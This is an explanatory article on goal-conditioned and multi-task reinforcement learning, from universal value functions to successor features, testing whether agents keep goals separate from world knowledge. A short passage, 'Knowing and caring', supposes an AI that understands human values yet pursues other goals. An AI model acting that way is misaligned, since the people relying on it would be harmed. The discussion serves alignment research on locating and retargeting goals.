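# Goal-conditioned and multi-task reinforcement learning: do agents trained on many goals keep goals separate from knowledge?

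## Goals, knowledge and four tests of separability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error. The agent isn't shown the right action, but receives a number called a reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Many well-known systems learned a single task this way, such as playing chess or steering a balloon through the stratosphere. Goal-conditioned and multi-task reinforcement learning train one agent on many tasks, and goal-conditioned agents also receive a signal that specifies which goal to pursue now. For example, a robot arm might use the same neural network to push a block to the left on one attempt and stack it on another.

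Blocks behave the same way regardless of where the agent is meant to put them, so it would be efficient for the network to store its knowledge of blocks once and hold the current goal in a small slot. But it could also learn a hundred unrelated policies, one for each goal. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two results from training, and whether anything like the slot appears in agents that never receive a goal as an input.

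### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

A toy world is enough to define the terms. Six rooms, numbered 0 to 5, form a ring, so room 5 is next to room 0. The agent starts in room 0 and can step clockwise (from 0 to 1, for example), step anticlockwise, or stop.

The *state* s describes the situation at a given moment, here the room number. An *action* a is one of the three moves. The *transition function* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; in the ring, every probability is 0 or 1. The *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, for instance 1 for entering room 2 and 0 for everything else. Together, these form a Markov decision process. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) treat the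 states, actions, transitions and starting conditions as describing the agent and its environment, and the reward function alone as describing the objective.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the total reward over an episode (one attempt from start to finish) or over what remains of it. Researchers usually give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … A *policy* π(a | s) is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its actions. A *value function* V(s) gives the expected return from state s. If γ = 0.9 and the reward is in room 2, an agent that takes the short way round collects its reward on the second step, so V(0) = 0.9.

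The 0.9 value of room 0 depends on both the location of the reward and the layout of the rooms. If the reward moves to room 3, the value falls to 0.81. If the reward stays in room 2 but a wall blocks the passage between rooms 0 and 1, the agent needs four steps and the value falls to 0.729. Value functions and policies both mix the goal with the layout of the world, and nobody can tell from their outputs alone how much the goal and the layout each contributed. The transition function does not involve the goal.

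This is why the basic distinction between model-free and model-based agents matters. *Model-free* agents store values or a policy and use them to choose actions directly. *Model-based* agents also learn an estimate of the transitions and rewards, and they choose actions by planning, which means running candidate action sequences through this model and comparing the predicted returns. If a reward changes, a model-free agent has to relearn its stored values by acting again, often over many attempts, whereas a model-based agent can correct its estimate of that reward and plan again.

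The labels describe what designers built, which may differ from what the agent learned. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that even a plain policy may implicitly contain a model of the world, since acting well often requires capturing how the environment responds. A *world model*, in the broad sense, is anything in an agent that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. It is explicit if it is a separate component, and implicit if researchers can recover it only by analysing the agent.

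In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson ran an early version of the experiment on rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and gave one group injections that caused nausea until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered pellets. The injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, though no press had ever led to sickness. They had apparently combined an old fact (the lever brings pellets) with a new preference (pellets are bad). Adams later compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Pairing the pellets with nausea sharply reduced pressing in the lightly trained group but had little effect on the heavily trained one. Some psychologists dispute that an internal model explains such results. Still, the comparison suggests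 that whether a learner keeps goals separate from knowledge can depend on the amount of training as well as on the kind of learner.

### Knowing and caring

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to think an AI could understand human values perfectly well and still not act on them. Predictions can be checked against reality, so minds that predict well converge on the same ones. Steering also depends on a destination, which can vary freely, so two equally able generals can fight on opposite sides. *Orthogonality*, from the same supplement, applies the idea to humour. An alien could learn to calculate which jokes humans find funny without finding any of them delightful. Critics have replied that a machine too confused to grasp what people mean by "happiness"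 would be too confused to be dangerous. They may be right that a dangerous machine would understand the word, but it might not act on that understanding. This is almost trivially true of an agent with a separate goal slot, which could hold an excellent account of human values among its facts while the slot contained something else. More hopefully, somebody could rewrite the slot without teaching the agent its facts again. Neither conclusion follows so easily for an agent whose goals and knowledge developed together.

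*If Anyone Builds It* warns that real AIs need not have separate modules for predicting and steering. One reason is that predicting well requires steering, because a predictor has to choose which experiments to run and which line of thought to follow. So goals and knowledge may be separable in principle, meaning that some possible agent keeps them apart, but still be intertwined in a given network. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this. World models trained on recordings of an agent pushing a block to a target failed when the task became avoiding the block, although the physics had not changed.

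### Three training regimes

Colas and colleagues define a multi-goal problem as one where the states, actions and transitions stay the same but there are many reward functions instead of one. Multi-task learning is a broader term, since tasks may also differ in their physics or starting points. They treat a goal as a pair made up of a compact code that the agent can take as input and a function that measures progress. In the ring, the code might be the number 4, and the function would give a reward of 1 for entering room 4. Because all the goals share one transition function, an agent could learn it once and use it for every goal, though the definition doesn't require this.

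Designers can give the goal to the policy as an input. The policy is then written π(a | s, g), and it receives the goal code g with the observation at every step.

Researchers can also vary the goal without telling the agent what it is. The reward then moves from room to room between episodes, and the agent has to infer its current location from where it has and has not found reward. Its policy, π(a | h), depends on its history h. Zhu writes a generalist agent's policy as π(a | h, g), which covers a related case where the agent is given the task but must infer from its history what kind of environment it is in. A history can contain evidence about the goal, the world, or both, and an agent that confuses the two will make errors that are hard to diagnose from outside.

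Designers can also train an agent on a single goal, such as winning at chess. The policy is then π(a | s), with no goal as input. Training never requires such an agent to distinguish between goals, and a policy can be excellent without representing its goal anywhere. If researchers do find a distinct and adjustable goal inside such an agent, they cannot attribute it to an input that the designers supplied.

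### Four tests

A goal is *separable* if someone can change it without also changing the knowledge the agent uses to reach it. Four tests help assess separability, and an agent can pass some and fail others.

The *swap test* changes only the goal input and leaves the network, state and history as they were. The agent passes if it pursues the new goal as competently as it pursued the old one. An agent that heads for the right room but starts bumping into walls fails, because the swap has also impaired its navigation. Passing is fairly weak evidence that goals and knowledge are separate, because an agent that used the goal input to select among unrelated policies would also pass.

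The *novelty test* repeats the swap with goals the agent never trained on. A set of memorised policies would include none for these goals. A pass is stronger evidence of separability when the new goals are far from the old ones, because a network may reach a target halfway between two familiar ones by blending what it does for each. A failure is also ambiguous, because the agent may lack the relevant knowledge, or may have it but fail to decode an unfamiliar goal.

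The *sharing test* asks whether an agent can immediately use a fact learned while pursuing one goal to pursue its other goals, without further practice at them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the everyday example of someone who wants to avoid injury and starts stretching after learning that regular stretching matters for that. The person's goal stays the same, but the new knowledge changes how they pursue it. Abel and Ho call this capacity of goals to combine with world knowledge "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior". Many neural networks stop updating their weights when training ends, so a new fact can reach the policy only through memory or recent observations. An agent with neither cannot be tested this way unless training resumes.

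The *location test* goes inside. Researchers look for the goal in the network's activations or weights, often with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from activations, and then alter what they found. Reading is not enough, because a network can carry information that its choice of action ignores. The agent passes if the edit makes it pursue another goal competently, with no ordinary retraining, which amounts to *retargeting* it. (One proposal for making AI safe, to find an agent's internal search process and point it at a better target, depends on success here.)

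Behaviour alone cannot replace this last test, because an agent's wrong move may come from a wrong goal or from wrong beliefs about its environment, and these need different fixes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) observes that an agent in a grid world may miss its goal while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the grid. The researchers therefore used probes to decode a map from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, and judged its moves against both the decoded map and the true one.

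### Two agents in the ring

In the six-room example, suppose two agents now receive a goal room as input. One uses a lookup table with 36 entries, one for each combination of current room and goal. Each entry holds the first move of the shortest route, clockwise if both ways are equally long, or "stop" if the agent is already at the goal. The other agent is a planner that stores the result of each clockwise and anticlockwise step from each room, twelve transitions in all, and searches them for the shortest route to the goal.

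Both agents pass the swap test: they take two steps clockwise when the goal is room 2 and two steps anticlockwise when it is room 4. If the planner breaks ties the same way as the table, the two agents agree in all 36 situations, so watching them in an unchanged ring can't tell them apart. The novelty test can. If both had trained with only rooms 1, 2 and 4 as goals, the table would have no entries for room 5, but the planner would work out that it is next door.

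Suppose the passage between rooms 0 and 1 closes while the agent is heading for room 2. The agent tries to step clockwise from room 0 and stays where it is. A planner records that this step no longer leads anywhere. An agent with the table can only correct the entry for room 0 and goal 2, which it will eventually do through trial and error.

The next request is for room 1. The planner searches its corrected transitions and gets there in five steps by going the other way round, through rooms 5, 4, 3 and 2. The agent with the table looks up room 0 with goal 1, finds "clockwise", and walks into the closed passage, because nothing it learned on the way to room 2 changed that entry. The closure made nine of the table's 36 entries wrong, spread over five of the six goals, and each needs its own correction. For the planner, it changed two of twelve transitions, one from each side of the passage.

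*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives a similar example using noughts and crosses. One player chooses its moves by minimax search, which assumes the opponent's best reply at every turn. Another looks its moves up in a giant table, and the two play identically. When three in a row loses instead of wins, the searching player still plays optimally, but the table loses to almost anyone. Shah's table has no goal input, so changing the goal is enough to reveal the difference between the players. The table in the ring example does take a goal as input, so revealing the difference there requires a change in the world.

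The planner has a weakness too, because its transition model records only what the agent has encountered. The agent discovers the closed passage by walking into it once, but it might never notice a new passage opened elsewhere. *Worksheet 9* (2019), from a university course, reproduces a standard experiment in which a maze changes after 1,000 steps, using two agents with learned models. The agent with an added bonus for exploring did better both before and after the change. So an agent can fail the sharing test because it never learned the relevant fact, even if its goals and knowledge are separate.

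The location test is useful when agents have no goal input. If the table and the planner are both built only to reach room 2, the table shrinks to six entries, one per room, and none of them holds the number 2. Changing its goal to room 5, on the opposite side of the ring, means rewriting all six. The planner still stores its destination as a single number, so changing that number is enough. A neural network trained on a single reward could resemble either agent, and its behaviour would look the same in both cases as long as the ring and the goal didn't change.

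## Universal value functions: one network for many goals

The lookup table in the ring needs an entry for every pair of room and goal, so a world with a million states and a million goals would need a trillion entries. Horde, an architecture from 2011, had a milder form of this problem because it needed a separate value function, called a demon, for each goal. It learned a fixed set of these demons in parallel from one stream of experience. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the demons with a single network that takes the goal as an input. Nearby goals usually have similar values, just as nearby states do, so a network that learns both patterns can estimate values for goals it never trained on.

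### Values that depend on a goal

The network estimates V(s, g), the return an agent can expect from state s if it pursues goal g as well as possible. Schaul and colleagues define the return for each goal with a *pseudo-reward* R_g(s, a, s′) and a *pseudo-discount* γ_g(s). If the goal is room 4 in the ring, the pseudo-reward is 1 for arriving there, and the pseudo-discount is 0 in room 4 and 0.9 elsewhere, so nothing after arrival counts. The rewards are called "pseudo" because the environment doesn't supply them. An agent on its way to room 1 can therefore use the same steps to improve its estimates for room 4.

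In the ring, V(s, g) is 1 if the goal is one step away and falls by a tenth with each extra step. A related function, Q(s, a, g), gives the return from taking action a and then pursuing g as well as possible. An agent that has learned Q can act by picking the action with the highest value for its current goal.

Schaul and colleagues compare two ways of building the network. The *concatenated* architecture joins the descriptions of state and goal into one long input and passes it through an ordinary neural network. The *two-stream* architecture has one network that turns the state into a short list of numbers φ(s), called an embedding, and another that turns the goal into an embedding ψ(g) of the same length. A simple operation then combines them, usually the dot product:

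V(s, g) ≈ φ(s)·ψ(g) = φ₁ψ₁ + φ₂ψ₂ + … + φₙψₙ

It is tempting to read φ as the agent's knowledge and ψ as its goal, but nothing in the training enforces that reading.

### Training in two stages

The two-stream design allows a shortcut when the values for many pairs of states and goals are already known, for example because Horde's demons have learned them. The first stage arranges these values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, then looks for a short vector for each row and each column such that their dot products reproduce the table. This method, called low-rank factorisation, ignores what the states and goals look like and can work even when the table has many gaps.

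In the second stage, the network φ learns to predict each row's vector from a description of the state, and ψ learns to predict each column's vector from a description of the goal. The networks can then produce vectors for states and goals that were not in the table. On Lava World, a small grid of rooms with deadly lava blocks, this two-stage method took about a tenth as many training steps as training both networks together from the start.

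The vectors can be surprisingly short. In a grid world with four rooms, three numbers for each state and three for each goal captured much of the table. One of the three seemed to distinguish the middles of rooms from the corners, and the other two together seemed to identify the room. As the vectors got longer, the agent's behaviour became optimal well before the value estimates stopped improving, so an agent apparently needs only a rough version of the table to act well.

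### Goals missing from training

To measure generalisation, Schaul and colleagues scored policies from 0 for random behaviour to 100% for optimal behaviour. In a one-room Lava World, they trained the network on a random half of the possible goals, using vectors of seven numbers, and it also produced policies of useful quality for the other half. This was interpolation, since every unseen goal had training goals around it.

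In a harder test, set in the four-room world, the network trained only on goals in three of the rooms and then received goals in the fourth. Its policy quality there was 24%, give or take 8 points, which is well above chance but far from competent. During training, the network had encountered the fourth room's squares as states but never as goals. The first layers of the two streams shared their weights, so what it had learned about those squares as states could carry over when they became goals.

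Pre-training helped much more when the network could also train on the new goals. In a three-room Lava World, a network that had trained on other goals performed well on the new ones after 1,000 samples, whereas one trained from scratch needed 100,000.

The team also tried the method on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat the pellet at a particular screen position. They trained 150 demons, built a universal network from 29 of them, and compared its predictions for five other pellets with those of the demons trained on those pellets. The value maps looked similar, but the researchers gave no scores for the resulting behaviour. Training tended to be unstable when a network learned from its own estimates instead of from the demons. In Lava World, this network generalised well after training on about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs, though it didn't reach optimal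 quality.

### Learning from missed goals

A robot arm that moves at random will almost never put a block in exactly the right place. Nearly every attempt earns the same reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gets round this by treating an attempt that misses its goal as a successful example of reaching the place where the block ended up.

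One of their test problems is a row of bits, each 0 or 1, in which an action flips one bit and the goal is a particular pattern. Every step earns −1 until the pattern is right. Suppose an agent starts at 0000 with the goal 1111, makes four moves, and finishes at 1100. The algorithm stores the four transitions with their original goal. It then stores them again as if 1100 had been the goal all along, and recalculates the rewards:

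| Move | State | Bit flipped | Next state | Reward if the goal is 1111 | Reward if the goal is 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | first | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1000 | third | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1010 | third | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1000 | second | 1100 | −1 | 0 |

The relabelled copy contains a success, so the network learns from it that flipping the second bit is a good move from 1000 when the goal is 1100. Later updates carry this information back to earlier states. Because the network takes the goal as an input, practice at reaching 1100 can also help it learn to reach 1111.

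Relabelling is valid because the goal influences which actions an agent chooses but not what those actions do. The training procedure therefore relies on a separation between goals and dynamics, whether or not the network learns to represent them separately. Relabelling also requires an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn about a policy from actions that a different policy chose, because an agent trying to reach 1100 would not have flipped the third bit twice.

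A standard algorithm solved the problem for rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and for 50 bits, which allow about a quadrillion patterns, with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. Their base algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling and learned all three almost perfectly with it, although the sliding task required goals taken from later moments in the same attempt, not only from the end of that attempt. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, then in all five after the team retrained it with noise added to its observations.

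They also found that an agent learned faster with many goals than with one, and recommended training on many goals even when only one matters. This suggests that what the network learns for one goal helps with others.

### Reaching a goal as a prediction problem

In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained agents without a hand-written reward. Contrastive learning trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Here, each pair combines a state and action from a recorded trajectory with a second state. In a matching pair, the second state comes from later in the same trajectory, and states the agent reached sooner are more likely to be drawn. In a mismatched pair, the second state is drawn at random from the agent's experience.

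The network that judges the pairs, called the critic, has two streams. One embeds the state and action as φ(s, a), the other embeds the possible goal as ψ(g), and the critic's score is f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)·ψ(g). Training raises the score of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best possible critic satisfies

f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

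where p(g | s, a) is the probability of being at g later on, with the distant future discounted, after taking action a in state s, and p(g) is the probability of being there in general. If an agent spends 2% of its time in some room, but 20% after a particular action, the ratio is 10. The denominator is the same for every action, so the agent can ignore it when choosing between them. The numerator is exactly the value Q for an agent whose reward is the chance of reaching g at the next step. So a critic that has only learned to sort pairs is also a value function. A second network, the actor, receives the state and the goal and learns to choose the actions the critic scores highest.

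The critic's probabilities depend on the agent's habits as well as the layout of the rooms, because they describe its behaviour averaged over all the goals it was pursuing when it collected the data, not its behaviour when it pursues g. For example, a step anticlockwise from room 1 takes an agent in the ring to room 0, which is next to room 5. But if the agent has mostly pursued rooms 1 and 2, it has usually turned back at room 0, so the critic would give room 5 a low probability.

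A goal can be a written instruction instead of a state. In *PRTS* (2026), the goal stream embeds the instruction, and a robot model learns to match it to states and actions during pre-training.

### Deeper networks and more goals

Most reinforcement learning networks have between two and five layers, far fewer than language models. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained much deeper contrastive agents on simulated walking, maze and manipulation tasks, and measured performance by how many of 1,000 time steps each agent spent near its goal. Networks of up to 64 layers did two to five times better than four-layer networks at manipulation, over 20 times better in long mazes, and over 50 times better on tasks with a humanoid body. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target with four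 layers but walked with 16. In one maze, performance was still improving when the critic's two streams had 1,024 layers each and the actor had 512.

Part of the improvement came from better knowledge of the world. In a maze where the agent must first move away from its goal, the four-layer critic gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor. Deep networks also collect better data because they explore more, so Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same recorded experience. The deep network did much better when the experience came from a deep agent, but both did badly when it came from a shallow one.

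However, Wang and colleagues found little evidence that depth helps contrastive agents that learn only from a fixed dataset, and extra layers did not help the usual methods that update values from their own later estimates. Adding layers may also be an inefficient way to get these gains. In *ANCRe* (2026), a 16-layer network with rearranged connections between its layers matched or beat a standard 64-layer network on the same kind of task.

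Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, increased the number of goals instead. Hindsight relabelling usually reuses each experience for only one or a few extra goals, because every added goal requires more computation. Their method, LEO, gives the network only the state. The network outputs values for all goals at once, and the agent uses the values for its current goal. A single pass can therefore update every goal. They tested LEO with 512 goals, ranging from collecting wood to reaching the deepest dungeon, on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. LEO ran 34% slower than ordinary single-goal learning, while relabelling every experience with all 512 goals was 264 times slower than LEO.

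LEO did better than the standard designs on hard goals but often worse on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the goal entering the network too late, which means the network must prepare outputs for 512 goals when the agent will use only one. Their best agents combine LEO with a conventional network that receives the goal from the start and can use all its layers for it. LEO finds rough solutions first, and the conventional network refines them. If bringing in the goal early improves performance, then training somewhat favors mixing the goal into the network's processing of the world.

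### Swapping, novelty and sharing

All these agents are built to pass the swap test, and they largely do. Changing the goal input changes where the agent goes, and it uses the same walking or grasping skills to pursue the new goal. But how well the agents do varies a lot from goal to goal. After a billion steps in Craftax, one of the combined agents collected a piece of wood every time, made a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts, and never made an iron one. It seems to have lacked the skill, since it was no better at making iron pickaxes before the goal was swapped.

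On the novelty test, universal value functions did well on goals that lay between familiar ones and poorly on goals in an unfamiliar room. Deeper networks handle new combinations of starts and goals better. Wang and colleagues trained agents on starts and goals at most three units apart in a U-shaped maze, then tested them on longer trips. The four-layer network completed only the easiest, at four units, while the 64-layer network sometimes completed the hardest, at six. The longer trips paired starts with more distant goals, which is a milder form of novelty than a new kind of goal. LEO can't be tested this way in its basic form because it has no output for a goal that was not on its list.

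The sharing test shows where these agents' flexibility comes from. Suppose an agent with hindsight relabelling bumps into the closed passage between rooms 0 and 1 on its way to room 2. The algorithm can replay that bump with room 1 as the goal, which lowers the value of stepping clockwise from room 0 towards room 1, even though the agent never practised that trip. The lookup table did much worse. But the algorithm has to update the values for each goal separately, and it needs further updates to correct the values in other rooms, since the best route from room 5 to room 1 has changed too. In this agent, the goals share mainly the stored log of experience, which is outside the network and which the agent can't use once training stops.

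### A separate goal stream is not yet a separate goal

The location test seems almost too easy for a two-stream critic, because the goal is the vector ψ(g), which anyone can overwrite. The actor in a contrastive agent, however, is a network that receives state and goal together and may mix them from its first layer onwards. Even in the critic, giving the goal its own vector doesn't ensure that the other stream contains only knowledge of the world.

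In the ring, suppose each embedding has six numbers. φ(s) could list the values of all six goals from room s, while ψ(g) is five zeros and a single 1 that picks out the value for goal g. The goal stream then only identifies the goal. Alternatively, ψ(g) could list the value of goal g from each of the six rooms, while φ(s) picks out the entry for room s. The goal stream then contains all the knowledge. Both solutions give exactly the same values, and so do countless mixtures, because multiplying φ by any invertible matrix and compensating in ψ leaves every dot product unchanged. Training for accurate values therefore does not favor any of these arrangements.

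The pointer arrangement might seem to be the hoped-for goal slot. But each number in φ(s) is still a value, so it combines the layout of the rooms with the best behaviour for one particular goal, and closing the passage between rooms 0 and 1 changes six of these numbers across four goals. The list also has no entry for "reach room 2 without passing through room 1". The planner could work out that route from its transitions, whereas the value network would need to learn it as another goal. (Successor features, which describe goals as weights on features of the world, loosen this restriction but don't remove the dependence on behaviour.)

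Some designers deliberately put knowledge of the world into the goal's code. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by how long it takes to reach it from every other state. In the ring, the code for room 2 would be (2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3), the number of steps to it from each of rooms 0 to 5. If the passage closes, the first number becomes 4, even though the goal is still room 2. Park and colleagues prove that such a code contains enough information for an optimal policy, and report that a learned approximation improved performance across 20 tasks.

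More recent evidence complicates this. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact distances in simulated mazes and used them to encode goals for agents that learn from fixed datasets. The exact codes made no statistically detectable difference in six of nine comparisons, and in the other three they sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The team then corrupted the codes until distant goals were ranked in roughly reverse order, but this lowered success by at most 6.4 percentage points. By contrast, re-encoding the agent's own position raised success in a large maze from 32% to 84%. These agents seem able to use a goal's code mainly as a label and learn the route elsewhere. But each corrupted code stayed fixed throughout training, so the networks had time to adapt to it, and the experiment doesn't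 show where a network keeps its knowledge when the code is good.

Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear Value Networks*, tested the separation more directly. They split the value into f(s, a)·φ(s, g), where f should capture what an action does next and φ where the agent needs to go. φ sees the state as well as the goal, because a goal vector that ignores the state points in the same direction everywhere and can't lead an agent round an obstacle. So φ is designed to hold some knowledge of the environment. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm on goals in one region, then let it practise on goals in another. If f had contained only goal-independent facts about the effects of actions, freezing it and retraining φ alone would not have hurt performance. The frozen version learned faster than an ordinary single network, which suggests that f held much reusable knowledge. But its performance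 levelled off clearly below that of the version in which both f and φ could change, and the researchers concluded that "such disentanglement is not fully learned". They suggest limited data as one possible reason.

An agent's knowledge can even change what it is effectively trying to do. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) introduced contrastive agents that pursue the same difficult goal in every episode. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, found that such an agent in effect maximises an implicit reward that depends on its learned representations. This reward changes as the agent learns, even though the goal input stays the same. It leads the agent to explore before it has found the goal and to return to the goal afterwards.

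A network that mixes facts about the world with goals can still contain those facts. In the ring, the rooms with value 1 for a given goal are exactly its neighbours, so someone with the full table of values could redraw the map. A theorem discussed later generalises this to any agent that is competent at enough goals. But a map can be recoverable without being separate from the goals, in which case the agent itself may have no way to correct a single passage on it.

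## Successor features: the goal as a vector of weights

Universal value functions mix facts about the world with goals. An agent could instead store what it will encounter if it follows a given policy, and calculate the value of that once it has a goal. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues built agents this way in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They extended Peter Dayan's 1993 scheme, which describes a state by how often the agent will later visit every other state under a fixed policy.

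### From features to values

Suppose an agent walks through a field where it can pick up apples and coins. The *features* φ of a step list what happened in it, here the number of apples and coins collected, and the *weights* w give the worth of each. The reward is the dot product r = φ·w, so with w = (1, 2) a coin is worth two apples. The value of a policy π then splits in two lines:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

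= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ^π(s, a)·w

E is the average over what may happen when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The vector ψ holds the *successor features*, the expected discounted totals of apples and coins that the agent will collect. Since ψ does not depend on w, the agent can learn ψ without observing any rewards, by using an ordinary value-learning algorithm and treating each feature as a reward. If the agent isn't given the weights, it can estimate them by regression from examples of features paired with rewards.

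### Reusing old policies

Suppose the agent has learned two policies for the field. Ignoring discounting, the first has ψ = (4, 0), meaning four apples and no coins, and the second has ψ = (1, 3). The agent can compute each policy's score for a given w before taking a step. For w = (1, 2), the scores are 4 and 7, so it should follow the second policy. If coins become a nuisance and w = (1, −1), the scores are 4 and −2, so it should follow the first.

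It can also do better than either policy. *Generalized policy improvement* repeats the comparison in every state and picks the action with the highest score under any of the old policies:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·w

With w = (1, 2), the agent goes after coins first. Suppose it has picked up one apple and two coins when it reaches a spot where the coin policy would find one more coin, worth 2, while the apple policy would find three apples, worth 3. It switches to apples and finishes with four apples and two coins, for a score of 8.

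Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as the best of the old ones from every state, provided the estimates of ψ·w are exact. If the estimates are off by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy for the new weights:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest practised weights + ε)

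where φ_max is the largest size the feature vector can have. An agent should therefore do well on a task that resembles one it has solved. But with γ = 0.9 the multiplier is already 20, so the guarantee is only worth much when the resemblance is close.

The method did better in experiments than the bound might suggest. Barreto and colleagues put an agent in four rooms containing three classes of object and changed the reward for each class every 20,000 steps, over 250 successive tasks. Its average return was more than double that of another method that also reused old policies. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions and also got better at reaching eight others it never trained on. However, its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had chosen in advance which quantities might matter.

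The main weakness of the method is that it can only express rewards that are weighted sums of the agent's features. If the features count apples and coins, no choice of w expresses a reward for visiting the lake. Barreto and colleagues reply that r = φ·w is not restrictive, because a designer can always add the reward itself to the list of features. This is true, but the agent then has to learn how much of the new feature each policy will meet, so it can no longer switch to the new goal immediately. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), proves that some guarantees still hold for rewards the features don't fully capture.

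### Asking about a policy nobody has practised

A library of old policies has gaps too. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, give the example of a traveller who knows the best café and the best restaurant in a new city. Other places serve both coffee and food, but finding them takes some research. The traveller's two policies, going to the café and going to the restaurant, don't include that research, so generalized policy improvement doesn't either, even when the traveller wants both coffee and food and the research would be worthwhile.

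Their solution is a single network, ψ(s, a, z), that predicts the successor features of many policies, where z describes the policy by the weights it is best for. The value becomes

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

Borsa and colleagues point out that the goal input to a universal value function specifies both the task and the policy. Here, w specifies the task and z specifies the policy, so an agent can estimate how well a policy for collecting coins would do on a task that rewards apples. Training also keeps the two separate, because the error used to update ψ depends on z but not on w. The agent can use any recorded step to update its predictions for any policy, including policies it has never followed.

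Borsa and colleagues trained agents on four tasks in a 3D room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Each task rewarded one kind of object. They then froze the networks and tested them on new weights. Some of these were negative, so the agents had to avoid certain objects, though training had included no negative rewards. All the agents did fairly well, and those with successor features did considerably better than those with ordinary universal value functions. At first, reusing the policies for the four training tasks worked better than using the network's policy for the new weights. The gap nearly closed when training covered a wider range of z.

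### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, have the agent learn the features from experience that contains no rewards. Their aim is now called *zero-shot reinforcement learning*. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) quotes a definition in which an agent first builds a compact representation of its environment from reward-free transitions. When somebody then specifies a reward, the agent must produce a good policy at once, without further planning or learning.

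The method starts from the *successor measure* M^π(s, a, s′), the discounted time the agent will spend in state s′ if it takes action a in s and then follows π. Anyone who knows M can value the policy for any reward by multiplying the time in each state by the reward there and adding up. M is far too large to store, so two networks approximate it:

M^π_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

F is the *forward* network, B is the *backward* network, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. Touati and Ollivier say F represents the future of a state and B represents the ways to reach a state.

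To turn a reward function r into a vector, the agent multiplies the backward embedding of each state in its data by that state's reward and takes the average: z = E[r(s)B(s)]. Substituting this into the sum for the value gives Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·z. The policy for z chooses the action with the highest value, π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z)·z. During training, the algorithm draws vectors z at random and adjusts F and B to predict which states each π_z will visit. If these predictions are exact, then for any reward function, the policy for its z is optimal.

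In the six-room ring, B can give each room its own slot, so that z lists the reward for each step spent in rooms 0 to 5. The goal "reach room 2 without passing through room 1" then becomes z = (0, −5, 1, 0, 0, 0). A list of values for single goals could not express this goal. From room 0, a clockwise step leads through room 1 to room 2, where the agent stays. With γ = 0.9, this gives F = (0, 1, 9, 0, 0, 0) and a score of 4. An anticlockwise step leads to room 2 the long way round, which gives F = (0, 0, 7.29, 0.81, 0.9, 1) and a score of 7.29, so the agent goes anticlockwise.

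Touati and Ollivier tested the method in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and on Ms. Pac-Man. With long enough vectors, it matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. It also handled tasks those agents could not, such as avoiding forbidden places or going to the nearer of two targets. Short vectors blurred the reward, and with vectors of 25 numbers, the agent in one maze often stopped right next to its goal.

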